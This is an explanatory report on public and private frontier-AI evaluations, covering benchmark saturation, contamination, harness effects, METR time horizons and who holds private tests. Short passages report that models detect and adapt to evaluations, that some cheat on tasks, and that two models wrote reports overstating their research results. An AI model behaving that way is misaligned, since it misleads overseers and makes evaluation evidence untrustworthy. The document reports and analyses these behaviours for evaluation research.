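# Public and private evaluations of frontier AI: who can check what the best models do

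## What is an AI evaluation, and what makes one private?

An AI evaluation is a structured procedure for measuring what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards restrain it. Developers run evaluations while they build a model and again before they release it. Firms that buy AI use the scores to compare products, and governments use them to look for signs that a model is dangerous. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so results for different models can be compared. Much of the argument about evaluations concerns frontier models, the most capable ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

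Researchers have traditionally published whole benchmarks, including the answers, so anyone with access to a model could check its score by running the test again. Many still publish everything, but a growing number of test makers withhold part of their tests, and the word "private" now covers several different kinds of secrecy.

### The parts of an evaluation

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, describes a test as giving an AI system an input and then applying grading logic to its output. In practice, an evaluation has four parts: the tasks, the harness, the scoring and a summary number. The harness is the software, tools, time and number of attempts a model gets during the test.

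For example, FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, consists of 338 original problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes how the benchmark is run and scored. The harness lets the model run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and allows it 1,000,000 tokens (fragments of words) for everything it reads and writes. At 660,000 tokens, the harness forces the model to submit an answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing. The overall score is the share of problems solved.

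Each part can change that number even if the model stays the same. A smaller token budget may cut off a model that was close to a solution. An error in the answer key means a right answer is marked wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more after finding errors in 42% of the set. Scoring is harder still when a task has no single right answer, so evaluators use human graders or a second model that marks the work against a written rubric.

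The number of attempts matters too, because a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If a model succeeds on 75% of runs and the runs are independent, it has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding all three times. Anthropic recommends the first measure, pass@k, for tools where one success is enough, and the second, pass^k, for products whose users expect the same behaviour every time. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the harness and how attempts were counted.

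### Capability, danger and safeguards

Most benchmarks measure capability, such as whether a model can prove a theorem or fix a bug. The evaluator usually wants to see the model near its best. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a badly chosen prompt or setting can make a model look weaker than it is. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan.

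Other evaluations test for danger or misbehaviour. Some measure dangerous capabilities. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of testing whether a chatbot can supply protocols for particular virology experiments. In an uplift study, researchers compare how people manage a task with and without a model's help. Researchers don't carry out real biological attacks, so all such results are proxies for the real risk. The results can also be hard to interpret. In one study of attack planning that CSET cites, differences in the participants' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did.

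Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as cheating on a task when it can. A model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently because of them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This makes good behavior in such a test weaker evidence than it seems. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, described models that cheat more and learn to recognize evaluations.

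Safeguard tests check whether testers can get past the restrictions that developers put on models to stop them from giving harmful help. This practice is called red-teaming. A score alone may not show whether a test measured capability or safeguards. A model that does badly on a weapons chemistry test may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and refuse to answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off, and why.

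The case for secrecy also depends on what a test measures. If a mathematics problem leaks, the test maker can no longer rely on it, but attackers can use a working method for getting round a safeguard as soon as it is public. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold some details of how they think people might misuse models to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

### How public tests wear out

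A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so alike, usually near the ceiling, that it no longer separates them. If the five best models all score between 96% and 97% on a 500-question exam, five questions separate the first from the last, and luck could account for that. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically alike and are approaching the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation, since the benchmark may still separate better models later. The definition does not depend on human performance. A test that separates the strongest models by more than measurement error is a discriminating evaluation, even if they all outscore humans.

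Saturation can be good news, because if the test was valid, the models have learned to do the task. Contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data, makes the score misleading. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam. Given only the identification number of a task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the official fix down to the line numbers. OpenAI also found signs of contamination in its own GPT-5.2 and in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

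The usual defence is a held-out set, the part of a benchmark whose questions the test maker does not publish or share with developers. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, gives entrants a public score while they work but bases the final ranking on a hidden set.

### Content and design

An evaluator can keep a benchmark's questions secret and still disclose other information about it. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method for combining the marks into one score. The design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

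A test can have private questions and a public design, or the reverse. The makers of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, keep the live questions secret but publish specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Another test maker could publish every question without explaining why a high score should mean "reasoning" or "safety". Truong and colleagues favour private content with a public design, because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, while outsiders can still dispute what the test is supposed to show. But outsiders cannot find errors in the answer key from the design alone, and the FrontierMath corrections suggest that even expert-written keys need checking.

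### Five things that can be private

The questions are the most obvious thing to hide, and here I mean the whole content of the test.

 

An evaluation's private problems can still be visible to a developer. FrontierMath has twelve public problems, and the rest are private. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and commissioned its 300 core problems. It owns them and can see all the problems and solutions except a holdout set, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI's competitors can't see any of those problems.

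The design may also be wholly or partly private. SEAL, a set of leaderboards from the data company Scale AI, ranks models on unpublished questions. Scale AI describes its general method and the broad subjects but not the specifics, so Truong and colleagues rate the openness of the design as only low to moderate.

Results can be private even when the test is open to all. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model and published only the strongest result. The published score was real, but readers of the leaderboard could not know how many other versions had been tested. Developers make results public in a system card, a document that reports their tests of a model, usually at release. A card might give a model's score on a coding benchmark and describe attempts to break its safeguards. The developer writes the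 card, and Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether someone has softened or left out a negative finding.

Outsiders may not have access to the model itself. Some developers use systems internally before releasing them, or offer versions with fewer restrictions to selected customers. Only people with access to these models can test them, even with a public benchmark that anyone can download.

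The last factor is the terms of the work, which cover who pays, who owns the questions, who may publish, and what the parties may say about each other. Epoch AI acknowledged on the forum page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that its contract had limited what it could disclose about OpenAI's part in the project. The Decoder reported that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed non-disclosure agreements, and that most believed only Epoch AI would use their work. OpenAI had also promised Epoch AI not to train on the material, but only verbally. Such terms affect how much weight a careful reader would put on a score, even though they don't change the test questions.

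A hypothetical test shows how these kinds of secrecy combine. A company hires forty accountants to write 400 sets of faulty accounts, and AI models have to find the errors.

| Aspect | In the invented test | Open to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The 400 sets of accounts and the answer key stay on the company's servers | No |
| Design | A manual explains which errors count and compares the scores with those of working auditors | Yes |
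| Results | A leaderboard shows three models; a fourth score stays unpublished | In part |
| Model | Three models are on sale; the fourth runs only inside its developer | In part |
| Terms | The fourth model's developer pays for the test and may block publication | No |

A bank that wants an AI bookkeeper can learn a good deal from the manual, such as whether the test covers the sort of errors its own staff make. But it cannot check the answer key, and it cannot tell from the leaderboard that there was a fourth model or who paid. If the company posted all 400 tasks tomorrow, most people would call the test public, even though the fourth model's score would still be missing.

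### Who holds them

Several kinds of organisation hold private evaluations. Developers have their own internal tests and the unreleased models to run them on. OpenAI says in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that it reports both internal and external benchmarks with each release and uses the results to help make decisions on deployment and safety. Commercial test makers such as Scale AI also hold private evaluations, as do the specialists they pay to write and mark questions, and non-profit evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI.

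Governments are the fourth. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, has evaluated frontier models with leading American developers, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST also runs a voluntary programme, AITE, that tests models on data their developers have not seen. Wilson (2026) reported that it would begin with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

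A third-party evaluator is anyone other than the developer who tests a model or reviews the developer's tests. This work can go beyond testing. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as one about how much computing power went into training, and "assessment" for any mix of verification and evaluation. They define an audit as a systematic assessment of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims, meant to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. The kind of access an evaluator has limits which of these jobs it can do.

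Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, although doubts remain about the science and the evaluators' independence, according to Huo (2026) in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful once evaluators have access.

How much the secrecy matters depends on whether public tests are good enough for frontier models. If they can still tell the strongest models apart and identify dangerous ones, private tests are a useful supplement that outsiders can do without. If they can't, a fairly small number of companies, contractors and agencies hold much of the best evidence about frontier AI, and it becomes important to know what everyone else loses by not seeing it.

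## Can public tests still tell the best models apart?

Some public tests can still tell the best models apart, but about half of the best-known benchmarks had largely stopped doing so by late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. A leaderboard always ranks one model first, so readers need some statistics to judge whether its lead is meaningful. "Public tests" here include those whose makers publish results for the leading models but keep most of the questions private, because readers see their scores on open leaderboards, just as they do for tests with public questions.

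### How big a lead has to be

Suppose two models take a 300-question exam and score 94% and 95%, a difference of three questions. Another 300 questions of the same kind would have given slightly different scores, and the standard error measures how much a score typically varies for that reason. For a score p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.4 points for the first model and 1.3 for the second. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 1.9 points.

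The one-point gap is therefore about half a standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.6-point lead for the first model to a 4.6-point lead for the second, so either could be better. The exam would need about 4,000 questions for a one-point gap at this level to be distinguishable from chance.

Evaluators can get more out of a short exam by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers to each. Both models tend to miss hard questions and solve easy ones, so much of the luck in which questions came up cancels out. Only the questions on which the models disagree matter. Suppose the second model alone solved five questions and the first alone solved two. The standard error of the gap falls from 1.9 points to 0.9. That still isn't enough to tell the models apart, because two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as five to two about 45%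 of the time. If the second model alone had solved six questions and the first alone had solved none, the figure would be about 3%. This method needs results for each question, which leaderboard totals don't provide.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues applied similar reasoning to 60 text benchmarks. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those with clear documentation, regular use and up-to-date leaderboards, and added others to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers then recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, size, languages and answer format.

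For each benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is e^(−R²). The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. They call an index of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high.

For example, the top five scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues put the standard error at 3.4 points, which gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92. Their standard error is much larger than the ordinary formula would give because they count only the square root of the number of questions, so the 500 problems count as about 22. They did this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results.

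The choice greatly affects the labels. With all 500 problems counted, the standard error is about 0.7 points and the index drops to 0.14, which is low saturation on the paper's scale, though the gap would still be too small to pass the usual 95% test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, first and fifth place were 11.4 points apart. The paper's index is 0.22, but the gap is almost nine standard errors by the ordinary formula. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full question counts, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band out of five. The order is therefore more reliable than any exact count of the benchmarks in each band.

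Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, against about 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend on its own was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated. This is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error, but it is also a real advantage of longer tests. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age.

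Several popular remedies made no clear difference:

- Open-ended answers did no better than multiple choice.
- Varied questions did no better than questions built from a template.
- Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
- Frequently cited benchmarks were not significantly more saturated once the researchers allowed for age.
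- Private tests saturated about as much as public ones, but the sample had only four of them, too few to say much about secrecy.

Frequent updates don't guarantee that a benchmark will stay useful for longer either. The makers of LiveBench regularly replace its questions, yet its index was 0.99, with the top models clustered around 79%. By the paper's definitions, this is closer to stagnation than saturation.

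The study's scores date from about late 2025. The top five scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described GPQA as clearly saturated. Other benchmarks on the list probably are too, although test makers have since released harder ones. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues warn governments against fixed lists of benchmarks, which officials often cannot update as fast as the tests become saturated.

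### One benchmark, several exams

Although we have assumed so far that both models took the same test, models compared on SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard measure of coding ability, often did not.

The original SWE-bench (2023) gave a model a reported bug to fix from one of 12 open-source Python projects, then checked the fix with tests the model could not see. Some of those tests rejected good fixes, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 for the version presented in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

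Developers then ran different parts of SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and moved to the full set with Claude 4. OpenAI used 477 from o3-mini onwards. Epoch AI, which runs its own tests of many models, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it uses 484. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that solves 382 of 477 tasks scores 80.1%. If it attempted the other 23 as well, its score could be anywhere from 76.4% to 81.0%. That is a range of 4.6 points, and OpenAI reported that the best published score rose by only six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before February 2026.

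The tools and settings varied too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. Anthropic dropped the planning tool and turned off extended reasoning for Claude 4, then turned reasoning on again for Opus 4.6. It averaged over five runs for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7, while Google averaged over ten for Gemini 3. The number of runs matters least because it affects only the precision of the average, whereas changing the tools or reasoning settings changes what the test measures.

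The harness's effect on scores varies by test and can be larger than the gap between rival models. On an ARC puzzle benchmark, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the model's score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth of what it had been.

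OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had asked at least six engineers to examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and the review found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In about a third of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the task never mentioned. One required a function named exactly "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name failed. In about a fifth, the tests checked for extra features. In one such case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the task described only one.

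OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them showed that it had memorized a parameter from the software's release notes.

The faulty tasks make later scores look odd. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, that OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model. Yet Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. That is only about 30 failures in 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82. Some of these passes may be good guesses about what the tests required, and others may come from memory. Progress over the last dozen points is hard to interpret, because so many of them came from tasks where an ordinary correct fix might fail. Clark nevertheless reads the score as saturation and treats the benchmark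 as a reliable proxy for general coding ability.

### Combining the tests

Combining many benchmarks is one way around the limits of a single one. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a statistical model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025). The statistical model assigns each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores rise as AI models improve. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so an AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once.

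This makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. It also reduces the influence of saturated tests. On the curve, a small gain in capability moves a score of 95% only about a fifth as much as a score of 50%.

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on its index, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. The index therefore still shows progress between generations, but it doesn't currently separate the top two models. Its margins of error can also be wide. GPT-4o scores 128.8, with an interval from 124.2 to 130.7 that contains the scores of several models released before and after it. Leads have also become short. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year after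 March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

A single overall score can also hide large differences between models on particular tasks. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by two points on the index, 161 to 159. Its lead was much larger on SWE-bench Pro, the coding benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, at 80.3% to 58.6%, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. The SWE-bench Pro result would have been more useful to a firm choosing a model for programming. Aigazine reports that the index now uses each model's best result across settings, so its scores may reflect better performance than a typical user gets.

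### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR measures how long a task a model can handle, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate changes as the human time increases. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

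People often misread this number. The two hours in a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the agent usually finishes much faster. The agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

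METR can't place the 50% point accurately without tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called its enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

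*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a major update that METR published on 20 November 2026, says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new test set has much longer tasks. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that takes a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). But most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, because paying enough experts to spend a week on each task would be slow and expensive.

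The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times as large as the normal differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect all models together, so it would affect a claim such as "a working week" more than the models' ranking.

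Increasing task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI models barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

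METR's time horizon is better evidence of which models are ahead than of how much real work an employer can hand over. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the real-world horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher. Those extrapolations start from scores on the Epoch index, so part of the gap may come from converting the scores into horizons. Still, METR says that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents do worse on messier ones.

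About 15% of METR's tasks were public in March 2026 (METR, 2026), so one of the best-known public measures of AI progress relies mostly on private tasks. Outsiders can reanalyse the results, as Fithian and ErnestScribbler did, but they cannot inspect most of the tasks for faults.

### New research and new proofs

Epoch AI's article on reasoning benchmarks argues that it no longer works to build benchmarks from tasks that are text-only, easy to grade, and done better by human experts than by AI within a few hours. It advises giving up at least one of those features. In an informal trial, Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and reported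 that the models struggled.

Tests of research ability use tasks that are longer, harder to grade, or both. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models wrote reports that overstated their results.

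This test is far from saturated, but it is a single problem, so the gap between 15% and 2% doesn't show which model is the better researcher. It also quickly becomes less useful for comparing models. Two newer models did better, but they already knew the human method.

In a similar test in its November update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. Models still have plenty of room to improve on such tasks, but only a few exist and people have to mark them.

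Long tasks also make testing slow. The Information reported in July 2026 that Noam Brown of OpenAI expects models to work for weeks at a time, so that evaluating one could eventually take longer than training it.

Mathematical proofs can provide evidence of a model's ability without a benchmark. When a company publishes a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, anyone can download the file and confirm every step. They don't have to trust the company or have access to the model. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem, but that takes far less work than checking the proof.

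On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, along with Lean versions. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs are excellent evidence of what AI can do at its best.

Published proofs are weak evidence of which model is better, or how reliable either one is. A company that publishes three proofs may have tried five problems or 500, and it need not disclose what the attempts cost or how much human guidance they had. People outside the company may also be unable to use the model. For instance, an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's new algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved problems that Epoch AI chose because a program can check the solutions,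 avoids some of this difficulty because the list is fixed in advance, so failures show up as well as successes.

### How good the public evidence is in each field

Public evidence of mathematical capability is strong, but the leading benchmark, FrontierMath, is close to its ceiling. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, its hardest part. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. *AI wasn't overhyped* (Todd, 2026) puts the best FrontierMath score by September at 94%.

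Some of the rise may come from the June corrections to the answer key. The 13-point lead is also less certain than it looks, because Tier 4 had 50 problems when it launched, and on a set that size the standard error of the difference would be nearly eight points. Published proofs and work on open problems are now better evidence of what the strongest models can do, though they can't be used to rank the models neatly.

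Coding has the most public tests, and they vary widely in quality. In June 2026, SWE-bench Pro still separated the leading models clearly, but Terminal-Bench 2.1, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, did not. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the new model scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88.0 for GPT-5.5. A test would need about 12,000 tasks to confirm a lead that small from two independent scores. For longer projects, METR's time horizons are probably the best public guide, though their margins of error are wide.

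Some benchmarks of office work still leave a great deal of room for improvement, but they may not separate the best models. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 10.8% of attempts passed, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.2%. With one attempt at each assignment, the standard error of a score is about four points, and repeated attempts reduce it only partly. The order of the top three therefore means very little, although a buyer can fairly conclude that none of them should do tax work unsupervised.

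Agents' Last Exam, another test of practical work, gave a much wider spread of scores. According to Latent Space, OpenAI claimed that its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 53.6, or 13.1 points more than Claude Fable 5.

In biology, public tests are a poor guide to what matters most, which is whether a model could help a novice carry out dangerous laboratory work. GPQA includes graduate-level biology, but it no longer separates the leading models. Even a hard written exam would not establish whether a model could give a novice that help. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 was its most capable model yet on biology and cybersecurity tasks. Readers have little public evidence for checking the biology part of that claim, because publishing the most relevant questions could itself be dangerous.

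Cybersecurity capabilities are somewhat easier for outsiders to check, because software flaws leave public traces. Epoch AI's July newsletter cited a spike in reported vulnerabilities after the release of Claude Mythos as a sign that AI was finding them at scale. Epoch's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) concluded from public evidence that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not determine how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Outsiders can detect a large jump in capability, but usually after the model is in use.

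Public evidence is weakest on misbehaviour, where a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested can distort any comparison. Buntz notes that OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model sometimes cheats. METR looks for cheating in its runs and has several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores. This protects its measure of capability, but it doesn't show how often a model would cheat when working for an ordinary customer. Readers who want to compare how often two companies' models cheat in ordinary use have to rely mostly on the system cards, for which each company chooses its own tests.

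## Who holds the private evaluations?

Organisations that hold private evaluations usually publish the scores, often describe the method, and rarely release all the questions. The table shows what outsiders can see in five well-documented cases. Government agencies also have their own tests, some of which are classified.

| Evaluation | Holder | Questions | Method | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
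| GDPval (office work) | OpenAI | 220 of 1,320 public | Public | Public for the 220 |
| Research automation index | Anthropic | Private work records | Outline public | Public |
| SEAL leaderboards | Scale AI | Private | Outline public | Public |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with OpenAI able to see most of it | 12 of 338 public | Public | Public |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Epoch AI | Public | Public, but Epoch charges for the checking programs | Public |

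### Inside the developers

GDPval tests whether models can do the kind of work professionals do at a computer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take an experienced person about seven hours on average. A model has to produce a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Experts in the same occupation then compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties.

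OpenAI released the instructions and reference files for 220 tasks, five from each occupation, and kept the other 1,100 private. The headline scores come from the 220 public tasks. If a model later did much better on these than on the private tasks, that would suggest it had trained on the public ones, but only OpenAI can make the comparison.

Other researchers can run the public tasks, though the grading is hard to reproduce without a panel of experts. OpenAI offers an automatic grader, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons, ahead of GPT-5, so OpenAI does not seem to have built the test to favor its own models.

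Readers of OpenAI's system cards can't rerun the company's other internal benchmarks. Some of the most useful internal evidence comes from sources other than benchmarks. Google and OpenAI have records of the tasks their own staff give to AI, which Naam used to estimate real-world time horizons. Developers also know, and have sometimes published, each model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage of training.

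*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. One of Anthropic's internal tests takes difficult moments from real research sessions and asks Claude to choose the next step. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article first describes the test as measuring whether Claude could pick a better step than the researcher, but later says the 51% is how often Claude matched the researcher's judgment. A model that always agreed with the researcher would score 0% by the first description and 100% by the second. Nobody outside Anthropic can examine the sessions to check which description is right.

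### Anthropic's 26% estimate

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it estimated Claude had led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories within a larger hierarchy. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated the level of automation on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to AI working alone. None of the work was rated at the top level, but more than 90% was rated as at least a collaboration between people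 and AI.

Those figures imply that at least 64% of the work was collaborative without being led by Claude. The headline number depends heavily on how the rater distinguishes collaborating from leading. If Claude had wrongly rated a tenth of the collaborative work as led by Claude, that would have added six or seven points to it. The rise since February is more reliable than the number itself, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way, because a generous rater would have inflated both figures.

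An outside reviewer could test the ratings with fairly little work by asking people to repeat a few hundred of them. But the reviewer would need to see Anthropic's internal records, which describe how the company builds its models. Until someone runs this test, the 26% is best read as Anthropic's informed estimate of its own work.

The same release included figures that only a developer could produce. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August and found that its live monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. IT之家 reports that a second system, which reviews actions afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people examine roughly the 50 most serious. Whether the number of blocks is alarming depends on what the agents were trying to do, which can't be determined from the totals.

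### Companies that sell both tests and training data

Scale AI built its business on human-labelled data, which developers use to train models. It also ranks those developers' models on its SEAL leaderboards. Specialists design and review each SEAL test, and Scale AI may exclude a model if its developer could have seen the questions during an earlier run, according to Truong and colleagues. Surge AI, which publishes the DAYJOB test of tax work, also supplies training data to developers and ranks their models.

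Scale AI has also developed tests with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation since February 2025, according to its post *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026). Scale AI builds and runs the benchmarks, and the government contributes specialist knowledge and interprets the results. In the post, Scale AI argues that the US government should commission more work from third-party evaluators. That may be good policy, but Scale AI sells this service, and the page ends with an advertisement for its data services.

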